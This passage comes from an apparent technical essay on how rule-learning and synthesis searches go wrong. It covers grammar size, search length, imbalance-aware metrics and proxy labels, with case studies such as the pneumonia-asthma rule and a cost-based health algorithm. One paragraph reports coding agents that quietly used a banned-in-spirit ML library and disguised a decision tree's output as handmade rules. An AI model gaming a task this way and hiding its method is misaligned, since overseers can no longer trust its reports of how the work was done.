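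The most direct experiment on grammar size comes from program synthesis, in which a tool writes a program that meets a formal specification. In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) gave five leading tools 180 problems and six grammars, each containing the one before it. The tools had 30 minutes per problem to find a loop invariant, a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats and helps prove the program correct.

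All five tools work in rounds. In each round, a learner proposes a candidate that agrees with the examples it has so far; it has none at the start. A checking program, the oracle, then either proves the candidate correct or returns a counterexample, an input on which the candidate fails. The learner adds the counterexample to its examples and begins another round.

Richer grammars let the tools solve some new problems but made them fail on others they had already solved. When the grammar gained multiplication by a constant, the tool CVC4 failed on 21 problems it could solve with at least one smaller grammar. The number of failures first fell and then rose as the grammars grew.

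To find out why, Padhi and colleagues recorded the rounds of one tool, LoopInvGen, and compared pairs of successful runs on the same problem with different grammars. In 65% of the pairs, the run with the richer grammar was slower. Of those slower runs, 27% also needed more rounds, meaning the learner proposed more candidates that fitted its examples but were wrong. Another 67% needed the same number of rounds, and 6% needed fewer. So overfitting accompanied the slowdown in about 18% of all pairs, and the larger search space alone was the more common reason. When the run with the richer grammar did need more rounds, though, it was slower in 79% of pairs.

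One small problem, a loop with four variables, illustrates the effect:

| Grammar | What it adds | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalities | Tests of whether two numbers are equal | No solution | No solution |
| Intervals | Greater-than and less-than comparisons | 19 | 0.32 s |
| Octagons | Addition and subtraction | 57 | 2.49 s |
| Polyhedra | Multiplication by a constant | 57 | 2.48 s |
| Polynomials | Multiplication of variables | 76 | 55.3 s |
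| Peano | Arbitrary integer arithmetic | 88 | 68.0 s |

LoopInvGen found the same invariant with Polyhedra and with Peano, and that invariant uses only comparisons, AND and OR. With Peano, the tool first proposed conditions such as (m − n)(x − y) = 1, which fitted the examples but had no bearing on the loop. The smallest grammar could not express any solution, so the best grammar for this problem was the second smallest, and nobody could have known that beforehand.

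Padhi and colleagues therefore ran several grammars side by side and took the first solution that any of them produced. The number of failures then tended to fall as the largest permitted grammar grew. They also built a version that needs less computation because it works through the grammars in a single run, starting with small expressions in small grammars. It solved 117 problems from a 2018 competition in 429 seconds, while the previous winner solved 115 in 2,191 seconds. A rich grammar did little harm in these tests as long as the tool tried the simpler possibilities first.

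### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Padhi and colleagues also proved that some of this disadvantage is unavoidable. Suppose patients differ only in their answers to three yes/no questions, so there are eight kinds of patient and 2⁸ = 256 possible classifiers. A learner with no randomness always makes the same guess after the same sequence of counterexamples. There is one empty sequence, 8 × 2 = 16 sequences of length one and 56 × 4 = 224 of length two, or 241 in total. The learner can therefore propose at most 241 classifiers within two counterexamples. If the grammar can express all 256, the learner cannot propose at least 15 of them within that limit, whichever counterexamples the oracle picks.

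In general, let X be the set of inputs, Y the set of outputs and m the number of counterexamples allowed. If the grammar can express more than

Σ |X|! · |Y|ⁱ / (|X| − i)!  (summed over i from 0 to m)

different functions, then for every learner there is a solvable problem that it cannot solve with m counterexamples. Some other learner can solve that problem, if only by guessing the answer first. The theorem thus rules out a learner that is efficient on everything, but a learner can still be efficient on the problems that people actually have.

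There is also a version for infinitely many inputs, but it requires a grammar that can express uncountably many functions. An ordinary grammar can't do this, because it produces finite strings from a countable set of symbols. Only the finite version therefore has consequences for rule search.

Padhi and colleagues define a grammar's "potential for overfitting" as the number of expressions that fit the examples but violate the specification. They also prove that enlarging a grammar can never lower this number, because every wrong expression in the small grammar is still in the large one. The theorem doesn't cover how often a learner picks one of these wrong expressions. That depends on the order of the search, which is why starting with the small grammars worked.

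All of this assumes an exact specification and an oracle that can check it. A wrong candidate wastes some of a LoopInvGen user's time, but the tool never returns it as a solution. A clinic has no such oracle, only 200 patients, some perhaps with the wrong diagnosis on file, and if a wrong rule fits them best, the search returns that rule. Padhi and colleagues exclude the case where the examples are the specification, since any program that fits the examples then counts as correct. They do mention work by Inala and Singh on that case, in which widening the grammar step by step took significantly fewer examples to find programs that worked on unseen data. That case is closer to classification, and the result favours the same order of search.

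### Does searching longer make rules worse?

A designer who has fixed the grammar can still choose how extensively to search it. Hill-climbing, the greedy method of classical rule induction, keeps only the best partial rule at each step. Beam search keeps the best b partial rules, and exhaustive search in effect considers every rule. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995) found in *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning* that more extensive search lowered accuracy on new cases in many of the real-world domains they tried.

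Their remedy was a layered search, which begins greedily and widens at each pass until it meets a stopping criterion. It was often more accurate than either greedy search or a moderately wide beam. Webb (1996) built a system that learns and applies every possible rule, and came to the related conclusion stated in the paper's title, *A heuristic covering algorithm has higher predictive accuracy than learning all rules*.

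In *A Re-Evaluation of the Over-Searching Phenomenon in Inductive Rule Learning*, Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008) point out that Quinlan and Cameron-Jones used a single scoring formula and no truly exhaustive search. Janssen and Fürnkranz repeated the comparison with nine formulas on 22 small and medium datasets, using hill-climbing, progressively wider beam searches and exhaustive search. They estimated accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation and did not prune the finished rules.

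Whether a longer search produced more accurate classifiers depended on the formula it maximised. Accuracy rose with search length when the formula was precision (the share of flagged patients who are ill) or the odds ratio (which compares the odds of being flagged for ill and well patients). It fell with more elaborate formulas, such as the relative cost measure, which subtracts a weighted false-alarm rate from the weighted share of ill patients that the rule flags.

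The choice of formula affected accuracy more than the length of the search did. Average accuracy stayed between 77% and 78.8% at every search width with the odds ratio, and between 80.4% and 81.6% with the relative cost measure. Even the least accurate search with the relative cost measure therefore beat the most accurate one with the odds ratio.

Janssen and Fürnkranz attribute the pattern to the two uses of a scoring formula in a greedy search. It measures how good a finished rule is, and it is also used to predict whether an unfinished rule will become good once it has more conditions. Suppose "marker above 40" flags 100 patients, 60 of them ill, and another condition flags ten patients, seven of them ill. The second condition has higher precision, 70% against 60%, so a greedy search that maximises precision chooses it. But a rule that starts there can never catch more than seven ill patients,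 whereas "marker above 40" might become an excellent rule once the search adds an age limit. An exhaustive search finds the better rule anyway, because it doesn't depend on predicting which partial rules will improve.

Their results for single rules fit this account. When each class got only one rule and precision was the search heuristic, exhaustive search raised accuracy from 64.67% to 68.55%, and the number of conditions rose from 6.82 to 9.59. In a later thesis, Janssen (2012) reports that exhaustive search mainly finds rules that are longer than those from hill-climbing but still apply to more cases.

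The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. More search usually gains nothing when a formula already works well in a greedy search, and it can reduce accuracy, as Quinlan and Cameron-Jones observed. A longer search can improve the results if the formula misleads a greedy search. In both cases, some rules score well by luck because the search compares so many. *Why Is Rule Learning Optimistic and How to Correct It* shows that adding imaginary cases to each rule's count only partly removes this optimism. It proposes scores that also adjust for the number of rules compared.

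Rijnbeek and Kors recommend exhaustive search as an alternative to greedy search for many problems, when computing time permits. Their study concerns short rules, so it combines a small language with a search that covers all of it. The limit on length keeps the number of candidates low, so the search can score every rule without testing millions that might do well by chance.

### Optimal against greedy

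The same issue comes up for decision trees, which classify a patient by a sequence of questions, each depending on the earlier answers. A greedy program picks the question that helps most, splits the patients by their answers and repeats this on each group. An optimal program looks for the best-scoring tree up to some size.

Greedy choice fails when two questions are informative only together. Suppose a patient is ill if exactly one of two tests is positive, and each test is positive half the time, independently of the other. Either test alone predicts the illness no better than a coin flip, so a greedy program has no basis for choosing either. An optimal program finds the tree that uses both tests and classifies everyone correctly, but it also finds every pair of irrelevant questions that happens to fit the records. The union bound cannot show which effect is larger, because it counts all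 the trees a program could return, and that number may be the same for both programs.

Recent results on rule lists are mixed. A rule list is a tree with one long branch. It checks its rules in order and returns the answer of the first one that applies. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, ran 12 learners that produce readable models on eight public datasets. One of them, CORELS, searches for the rule list with the best balance of accuracy and length. With 1,200 training cases, its average error was 23.0%, compared with 24.2% for a greedy rule list.

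Nearly all of that advantage came from two of the seven datasets large enough for this test. CORELS was 4.7 points better at predicting who earns over $50,000 and 4.0 points better at predicting which telephone customers leave. On the other five it was better once, tied once and worse three times, and its average rank among all the learners was slightly worse than the greedy list's.

Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of search effort. Kumar and colleagues stopped CORELS after 10,000 steps, so its lists may not have been optimal. CORELS also worked with each number only as one of four ranges, which restricted its language. The error rates for trees are even closer. TAO, which revisits a tree to improve its splits, averaged 22.3% error with 1,200 cases. FIGS, which greedily grows a sum of small trees, averaged 22.0%. These differences are too small, and the languages too different,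 to support a general preference for optimal or greedy search.

### A language model that writes rules in Python

Kumar and colleagues' main experiment enlarges the language much further. Their program, CLIPPER, replaces the search procedure of an older rule learner, SLIPPER, with a language model that writes each rule as a short Python function. In every round, CLIPPER gives more weight to the training cases that the existing rules fit badly and shows the model up to 100 of them. It then scores the model's rule on the whole training set and keeps or rejects it. The final classifier adds up the weights of the rules that apply to a case, without using a language model.

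CLIPPER did better than SLIPPER at every training size when both could look at only 100 cases per round. With 1,200 training cases, the average error was 22.5% for CLIPPER and 23.4% for SLIPPER. If the size of the language decided the matter, CLIPPER should have done badly on small samples, because Python can express practically any classifier and so, by the counting argument, has enormous potential for overfitting. For tables of data, however, the prompt asked the model for a plain list of conditions joined by AND, much like SLIPPER's own rules, so this result mostly reflects a better search rather than a richer language.

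The text experiments separate the effect of a smaller grammar from that of a shorter search. In one version, the model could only test whether a word occurs in the text, as in SLIPPER. In the other, it could read the raw text and write patterns that match phrases or numbers. In these experiments, SLIPPER searched the whole training set in each round, while CLIPPER was still given at most 100 cases. The table gives the error on test cases.

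| Datasets | Training cases | SLIPPER, word tests | CLIPPER, word tests | CLIPPER, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five older sets of messages and reviews | 50 | 34.2% | 29.3% | 28.2% |
| Five older sets of messages and reviews | 750 | 26.0% | 16.4% | 14.8% |
| Abstracts of economics papers | 50 | 17.7% | 13.6% | 13.2% |
| Abstracts of economics papers | 750 | 8.4% | 9.0% | 6.9% |

On the older datasets, most of the improvement came from replacing the search while keeping the language, and the richer language added one or two points. Those figures probably overstate the model's advantage. The datasets have been public for years, so the model may have seen them in training. Also, nearly half of SLIPPER's overall deficit at 750 cases comes from YouTube comments, where SLIPPER's error rose as the data grew. The labels of the economics abstracts appeared after the model's training ended. On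 those abstracts, the model's advantage in the shared language disappeared with enough data, and the richer language put CLIPPER ahead.

In a separate task, extracting values such as a patient's age or sodium level from medical notes, rules written in full Python found 91.4% of the requested values, while rules limited to text patterns found 86.0%. The share of returned values that were correct was almost the same, 96.1% for Python and 96.3% for text patterns, so Python, the larger language, found more values without making noticeably more mistakes.

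CLIPPER's large language does so little harm partly because CLIPPER tries very few of its rules. In the text experiments it scored one candidate per round for fewer than 100 rounds, compared with the 100,000 candidates in one of Žegklitz and Pošík's runs. The model also uses some knowledge of the subject to choose its candidates, which is a strong and useful search bias. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of columns and categories with meaningless codes, average error on the eight tabular datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. Error rose by 3.3 points on the drinking-water data but fell by 2.2 points on the college data, so knowledge of what a column means can evidently mislead as well.

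### Can a reader catch the mistakes?

Another common argument for small grammars is that they produce rules a person can read, and a reader can reject a bad rule whatever its score. This works very well for some faults. A doctor who sees "referred to oncology" in a diagnostic rule will know that the column is empty for new patients, and anyone can see that "age below 40" is not a blood test. The training score reveals neither problem. A reader's medical knowledge also comes from outside the 200 records, so chance patterns in those records don't affect it.

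A reader who can spot an implausible rule may still miss a wrong rule that sounds plausible. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim collected about 3,000 judgments of rule plausibility from online workers and found no strong preference for simple rules. In some domains people leaned slightly towards longer ones. They relate this to known errors of judgment such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "A and B" as more likely than "A" alone because the added detail makes a better story. A reader who makes this error would tend to approve the extra conditions that a search adds to fit noise. The study weakens the case for readability but doesn't refute it, because it measured plausibility rather than the detection of errors, and its online workers were not doctors.

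Even a sensible rule may have close alternatives that the reader never sees. In one of Kumar and colleagues' published traces, CLIPPER was predicting which telephone customers would leave. It returned a rule for customers with fibre-optic internet, a month-to-month contract and payment by electronic check. The model had also tested versions that replaced the payment method with paperless billing or a monthly charge above 80. On SLIPPER's measure of a rule's worth, the three versions score 0.243, 0.254 and 0.252, so the returned rule was slightly the worst. A manager who reads only that rule might conclude that electronic checks drive customers away, although the data hardly distinguish this explanation from the other two.

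A readable rule also doesn't show how it was found. Kumar and colleagues also gave the whole task to general-purpose coding agents and asked each for a short series of if/then rules. They meant the agents to work out the rules by examining cases, but in 10 of 24 runs, an agent using the model Sol installed a standard machine-learning library. In one run it fitted a decision tree and copied the tree's splits out as ordinary comparisons, so the submitted program looked just like the handmade rules the researchers wanted. They discovered the shortcut from the network logs. After they explicitly banned it, Sol's average error on the seven main datasets rose from 20.7% to 22.9%.

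Length is also a practical limit. CLIPPER classifiers for tabular data typically had 4 to 14 rules, but one version produced between 1 and 74. The rules for extracting a single kind of value from medical notes ran to about 80 lines of code. A prediction depends on the summed weights of all the rules that apply, so readers can't tell what the classifier will do by checking each rule separately.

Omissions are the hardest faults to see in a rule. In the clinic where patients are ill if their marker reading is above their age, the rule "marker above 40" is short and medically sensible, but wrong for a quarter of patients. A doctor could read it many times without objecting, because nothing in the rule shows that the grammar left out the comparison between marker and age.

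## How can a rule that holds up on new data still be the wrong rule?

Suppose the clinic applies its chosen rule to 10,000 new patients and gets almost the same score as before. The sampling gap is then close to zero, so luck doesn't explain the score. But the clinic used the same fitness function, the same kind of label and the same source of patients both times. If any of these is wrong for the clinic's purpose, the new score contains the same mistake as the old one, and the specification gap between the score and the rule's worth to the clinic remains.

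### Ninety-five per cent accurate and useless

Suppose the clinic screens 1,000 people for a disease that 50 of them have. A rule that never flags anyone is right about the 950 healthy people, so its accuracy is 95%. A broad rule catches 40 of the 50 ill people but wrongly flags 80 healthy people, so it is right 910 times and its accuracy is 91%. A search that maximises accuracy would choose the first rule over the second, even though the first finds none of the ill people.

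The cause is class imbalance, a large difference in how often the classes occur. Missing every ill person lowers accuracy by only five points here, so a rule that catches some of them gains little accuracy and can easily lose more through false alarms.

Several other measures give the rare class more influence. Balanced accuracy averages two shares: the share of ill people that the rule flags, called recall, and the share of healthy people that it leaves alone. For the broad rule that is (40/50 + 870/950) / 2, or 0.86, and for the rule that never fires it is 0.50. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged people who are ill. With TP and TN for true positives and negatives, and FP and FN for false ones,

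F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between the rule's answers and the true classes. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a rule whose answers are unrelated to the disease:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The table adds a narrow rule, which catches only 25 of the ill people but raises just 10 false alarms.

| | Never fires | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
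|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people caught | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| False alarms | 0 | 80 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 91% | 96.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0 (by convention) | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The silent rule scores lowest on all three replacements. The broad rule scores highest on balanced accuracy, while the narrow rule scores highest on F1 and the Matthews coefficient.

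Two in three of the broad rule's alarms are false, but this barely lowers its balanced accuracy, which counts the 80 false alarms as a share of 950 healthy people. If half the population were ill, a rule that caught the same share of ill people and wrongly flagged the same share of healthy people would still have a balanced accuracy of 0.86, but nine in ten of its alarms would be correct. Balanced accuracy is therefore a proxy too. It corrects one fault of accuracy but can still give a high score to a rule whose alarms the staff soon learn to ignore.

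Some classifiers output a number, which the designer compares with a threshold. Such a classifier can also be scored by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher output than a randomly chosen healthy one. Doucette and Heywood (2009) used an efficient estimate of it as the fitness function and trained on samples with equal numbers from each class. The AUC measures how well a classifier ranks people, so it can be high even if the threshold is badly placed. For a yes/no rule, which has no threshold to adjust, the AUC is the same as balanced accuracy.

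### What is a missed patient worth?

The disagreement between the measures is really about how many false alarms it is worth accepting to catch one more patient. A designer can state this directly as an error cost. If a missed patient is as bad as c false alarms, the search should minimise

cost = c × FN + FP.

The total penalty is then 50c for the silent rule, 10c + 80 for the broad rule and 25c + 10 for the narrow rule. The broad rule beats the silent rule if c is above 2. The narrow rule is best if c is between 0.4 and about 4.7, and the broad rule is best above that.

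Using accuracy is equivalent to setting c at 1. Using balanced accuracy is equivalent to setting it at 950/50, or 19, because one missed patient lowers the score as much as 19 false alarms do. If only five people in 1,000 were ill, c would be 199. A designer who chooses balanced accuracy therefore also chooses a weight for missed patients that depends on how rare the disease is, regardless of what happens to patients whose illness is missed.

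Under F1, the trade-off between missed patients and false alarms depends on the rule's current score. Catching one more patient raises F1 only if it adds fewer than 2/F1 − 1 false alarms. This limit is 3.25 for the broad rule and falls towards 1 as the rule approaches perfection.

A clinic that knows what follows an alarm can do better than any of these defaults. c might reasonably be 50 if a flagged person only needs a second blood test, but it should be far lower if the next step is surgery. Weighting the errors this way still leaves a proxy, because someone has to choose c and the formula treats all misses as equally bad, but it lets a doctor see the trade-off and object to it.

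### Experiments with class-sensitive fitness

Most of the evidence on these measures comes from genetic programming, which evolves expressions stored as trees. In *Fitness Functions in Genetic Programming for Classification with Unbalanced Data*, Patterson and Zhang tested genetic programming on two benchmark and two synthetic datasets. When accuracy was the fitness function, the evolved classifiers strongly favoured the majority class. Two new fitness functions substantially improved results for the minority class.

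Bhowan, Johnston and Zhang (2009), in *Differentiating Between Individual Class Performance in Genetic Programming Fitness for Classification*, found the same bias, developed four replacement fitness functions that score each class separately, and reported good accuracy on both classes with them. They extended the work to further fitness functions and a range of real problems in *Developing New Fitness Functions in Genetic Programming for Classification With Unbalanced Data* (2012). Their functions change only the score, so the search can use the unbalanced data as they are.

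One of their replacements is the geometric mean of the two class accuracies, which is zero if the classifier gets every case in either class wrong, so a silent rule gets the worst possible score. Another, the correlation ratio, uses the classifier's numerical outputs before any threshold is applied. It compares the distance between the two classes' average outputs with the overall variation in the outputs, and adds a point if each average is on the correct side of zero.

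Fitzgerald and Ryan, in *A hybrid approach to the problem of class imbalance*, tested both against accuracy, balanced accuracy and the Matthews coefficient. Their expressions used only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to combine a dataset's columns with constants, and a very short grammar could define them. Each run kept a population of 500 for up to 60 generations. They trained on two thirds of the cases in each of five datasets, tested on the rest, and ran every method 50 times per dataset.

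They also tried resampling, giving each candidate its own random training sample in every generation. The share of majority cases in each sample was drawn at random between the original shares of the two classes. Candidates that depended on a specific class balance or on a few specific cases tended to lose their advantage in the next generation.

The table shows average results on test cases for two of the datasets. The minority class makes up 10% of the proteins in the first, which come from the bacterium *E. coli*, and only 1.5% of those in the second, which come from yeast.

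| What the search maximised | *E. coli*: accuracy | *E. coli*: minority missed | *E. coli*: majority misclassified | Yeast: accuracy | Yeast: minority missed | Yeast: majority misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.1% | 91.1% | 3.8% | 99.2% | 44.6% | 0.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75.7% | 36.9% | 22.6% | 83.7% | 32.9% | 16.1% |
| Matthews coefficient | 79.8% | 56.8% | 15.4% | 99.1% | 46.6% | 0.3% |
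| Correlation ratio | 70.3% | 36.2% | 28.5% | 98.3% | 33.4% | 0.7% |
| Geometric mean | 78.8% | 43.4% | 18.2% | 85.4% | 32.6% | 14.3% |
| Balanced accuracy, resampled | 72.2% | 8.5% | 30.3% | 87.4% | 29.1% | 12.4% |
| Matthews coefficient, resampled | 71.8% | 6.6% | 31.0% | 99.2% | 32.9% | 0.4% |

On the *E. coli* data, the search for accuracy produced classifiers that were 86% accurate on the test set but missed nine in ten minority cases. A rule that never predicted the minority class would have scored slightly higher, at 88%. With every replacement fitness function, the classifiers found far more minority cases but also raised more false alarms.

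The yeast results are less favourable to balanced accuracy. The test set contained seven minority cases and nearly 490 others. Classifiers evolved for accuracy missed 3.1 of the seven on average and raised about one false alarm, while those evolved for balanced accuracy missed 2.3 and raised nearly 80. Even under balanced accuracy, detecting an extra 0.8 of a case did not make up for some 77 more false alarms, so the second group scored slightly lower on that measure on test data (75.5% against 77.6%). Their AUC was much higher (0.78 against 0.61), which means they ranked the proteins better, but the fixed threshold of the finished classifier made poor use of the ranking.

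The Matthews coefficient made almost no difference on the yeast data until Fitzgerald and Ryan added resampling. It then found as many minority cases as balanced accuracy did, with about two false alarms instead of 80. The choice of training cases evidently mattered as much as the formula. (The Matthews formula printed in their paper has two wrong factors in its denominator, which would let scores exceed 1. This may be only a misprint, but it is a reason for some caution about those rows.)

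Using accuracy as the fitness function didn't always produce the most accurate rules either. On a liver-disorder dataset with 42% of cases in the minority class, it gave a test accuracy of 71.0%, compared with 74.7% for balanced accuracy and 74.0% for the Matthews coefficient. The order was similar on data about survival after surgery. A plausible explanation is that rules predicting the majority class for nearly every case are easy to find and score well, so the population converges on them before better rules appear.

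Class-sensitive measures can also widen the sampling gap. The *E. coli* training set held 22 minority cases, which balanced accuracy gives half the weight. The evolved classifiers missed under 1% of the minority cases in training and 37% in the test. In the screening example, the broad rule's balanced accuracy has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points on 1,000 people, about three times that of its plain accuracy, because it depends heavily on 50 patients. A designer who switches to a measure closer to the intended objective therefore gets a score that depends more on chance, and needs more cases of the rare class to compensate.

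Imbalance is only part of what makes a classification problem hard. The columns may also lack the information needed to separate the classes, and a better fitness function cannot add it. Arvind Kumar's *A new fitness function in genetic programming for classification of imbalanced data* reports AUCs for nine datasets. The new function reached 0.975 on a dataset with a 92:8 split, but only 0.704 on the most balanced one (59:41) and 0.714 on the most imbalanced (99:1).

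### Pricing the errors in a credit dataset

Cao, Le Khac and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Fitness Functions in Genetic Programming for Classification*, applied two of Bhowan's fitness functions to credit data. One adds the accuracies on the two classes, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as balanced accuracy. The other also rewards classifiers whose wrong outputs are close to zero, on the reasoning that such mistakes are nearly right. It measures closeness by the largest and smallest wrong outputs in each class, so a single extreme output can change the score greatly. Cao and colleagues therefore tried one version that uses the mean wrong output instead and another that uses the median.

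Cao and colleagues used German Credit data on 700 good and 300 bad cases, with half of each for training and half for testing. According to the documentation distributed with the data, accepting a bad customer is five times as costly as rejecting a good one, but Cao and colleagues did not use these costs. The last column below applies them to the published rates, with counts scaled to 500 test cases.

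| Method | Accuracy | Bad customers accepted | Good customers rejected | Cost at 5:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 70.0% | 150 | 0 | 750 |
| Reject everyone | 30.0% | 0 | 350 | 350 |
| Decision tree | 75.8% | 74 | 47 | 417 |
| Evolved, sum of class accuracies | 75.7% | 36 | 85 | 267 |
| Evolved, with largest and smallest wrong outputs | 67.8% | 27 | 134 | 267 |
| Evolved, with mean wrong output | 75.2% | 35 | 89 | 262 |
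| Neural network (multilayer perceptron) | 84.8% | 36 | 40 | 220 |

(The costs come from the unrounded rates, so they can differ by a few units from what the rounded counts give.)

The decision tree and the first evolved classifier are almost equally accurate, but the tree costs over 50% more. At these costs, a bank would lose less by rejecting every applicant than by using the tree. The second evolved classifier is less accurate than accepting everyone, but costs a third as much. It raises about five false alarms for each extra bad customer it detects, so it ties with the simpler function when accepting a bad customer costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. It would be the better choice only if that ratio were higher.

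The neural network beat every evolved classifier here, and so did a class-weighted support vector machine, a standard method that fits a boundary between the classes. This qualifies a result in Bhowan's doctoral thesis, *Genetic Programming for Classification with Unbalanced Data* (2012), where classifiers evolved with class-sensitive fitness outperformed support vector machines, especially when the imbalance was large. The thesis describes the rival methods as biased towards the majority class. Class weights give a support vector machine much the same correction that the new fitness functions give to evolution, so most of the benefit may come from the correction rather than from evolving the classifier. The thesis also treats the two class accuracies as separate objectives, which lets the designer see the alternatives before choosing how much of one accuracy to give up for the other.

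A bad metric is the easiest specification error to detect. Scoring the silent rule on a held-out sample only confirms its 95% accuracy, but the four counts in the confusion matrix for the same sample show that the rule caught nobody. Researchers in this field found the problem by reporting errors for each class.

In the credit experiments, Cao and colleagues set out to detect card fraud, but the labels in the German data separate good credit risks from bad ones. A person can be a bad risk without committing fraud, and a thief can use a good customer's card. No metric computed from these labels, however it is weighted, measures how well a classifier detects fraud.

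### The rule that asthma is good for pneumonia patients

A label can accurately record an outcome that is the wrong one to predict. The best-known example comes from a comparison of machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, published by Gregory Cooper and colleagues in 1997. The aim was to help hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. The records covered about 14,000 patients, of whom roughly 11% died.

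One of the methods, a rule learner, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Rich Caruana and colleagues retold the story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) and explained that the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

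Suppose asthmatic patients have a 20% risk of dying if sent home and a 5% risk in intensive care, and all of them went to intensive care. Their recorded death rate is then 5%, well below the average, so a rule that calls them low-risk scores well. It will score equally well on any number of new patients, as long as hospitals keep sending asthmatics to intensive care. If a hospital follows the rule and sends 1,000 of them home, about 200 will die instead of 50.

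The label recorded whether patients died under the treatment they received, but the admission decision depends on what would happen to them without it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is a causal failure, and the intervention is the hospital's decision to act on the rule.

A random held-out sample could not have revealed the problem. The held-out patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care, so asthma predicted survival among them too. A better metric would not have helped either, because every count in the confusion matrix depends on the same label. People found the problem because they could read the rule and knew enough medicine to disbelieve it.

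According to Caruana and colleagues, the most accurate model in the project was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of risk factors. The researchers still chose logistic regression because they could inspect it, and they considered the network too risky to use on patients. If the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the network had surely learned it too, and it might have learned other harmful patterns that no readable rule had revealed.

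In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the pneumonia data. It adds up a separate contribution from each risk factor and from some pairs of factors, and an expert can view each contribution as a graph. The asthma effect appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons. Because the contributions are separate, doctors can correct the suspicious ones by hand.

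Deleting the asthma column would be a weaker repair. Rules that treat asthmatics as low-risk would still score well against the label, and other columns, such as a record of wheezing, partly reveal who has asthma. A search can use those columns to rebuild the pattern in a form that is harder to recognise.

Changing the label addresses the cause more directly. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper et al., 2005) counts severe complications as well as death, so an asthmatic patient who nearly died in intensive care is labelled high-risk. The new label still misses patients whose treatment prevented the complications. To learn the risk of staying at home, a hospital needs data on comparable patients who stayed at home, but collecting such data on the patients in most danger would be unethical.

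### Health costs in place of health needs

The asthma rule was odd enough for a doctor to notice, but a label can do as much damage when the resulting classifier looks normal. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) showed this in a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as additional nursing and more appointments. The program did not come from a grammar-constrained search, but any method that learned from the same label would have the same problem.

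The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs. As a proxy for need, it predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, since sick people tend to need expensive treatment and insurers record every payment. But cost measures the care that people receive, and people with the same illnesses don't all receive the same care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The reasons they discuss include poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors.

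Their data covered about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital. The program did its assigned task well, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But their health differed. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, the cutoff for the top 3%, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. If equally sick patients had had an equal chance of enrolment, the Black share of those enrolled would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

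A held-out sample with cost as its label would have confirmed that the program predicted cost accurately for both groups. Reading the program would probably not have revealed the fault, because it did not use race as an input and a rule such as "high past spending means high future spending" is sensible. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because the hospital's records also contained diagnoses, blood pressure readings and other measures of health, which let them test the program against measures closer to its purpose.

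They then trained two models on the same patients with the same method, changing only the label. One predicted total cost and the other predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% by predicted cost and 26.7% of the top 3% by predicted conditions. They also worked with the program's manufacturer, which confirmed the original result on a national dataset of 3.7 million patients. A label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%.

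The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer diagnoses on file, so the new label may still understate the needs of people with poor access to care. It is better than cost because it is closer to the objective. The experiment shows that a lot can depend on the choice of label, which designers often make simply because the data already has a column for it.

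### Food, poison, food, poison

Even with a suitable metric and correct labels, a dataset can contain an accidental pattern that makes the task easier than it will be in use. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes such a case from an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune on catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that learns a new task loses what it knew before.

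The researchers evolved small networks that controlled simulated animals. Each animal met a series of objects several times and received a reward for eating food and a punishment for eating poison. To do well, it was supposed to learn during its lifetime which objects were safe. In each generation, the researchers randomly changed which objects were edible so that evolution could not build a fixed list of safe foods into the networks.

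Lehman and colleagues report that networks soon evolved that performed very well with almost no connections. These networks ignored most of their inputs, including those that identified the objects. The researchers who ran the experiment then found that their program always alternated food and poison. A network could therefore be right every time by eating after poison and abstaining after food, without learning anything about the objects.

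This strategy passed a kind of test on new data in every generation. The edible objects kept changing, which is a stricter test than a held-out sample of the same objects, but the new series alternated just as the old ones had. In terms of the two gaps, the strategy scored nearly perfectly both on the sample and on average across the population. It was almost worthless on the intended objective, because if food and poison are equally common and come in random order, reversing the last result is right only half the time.

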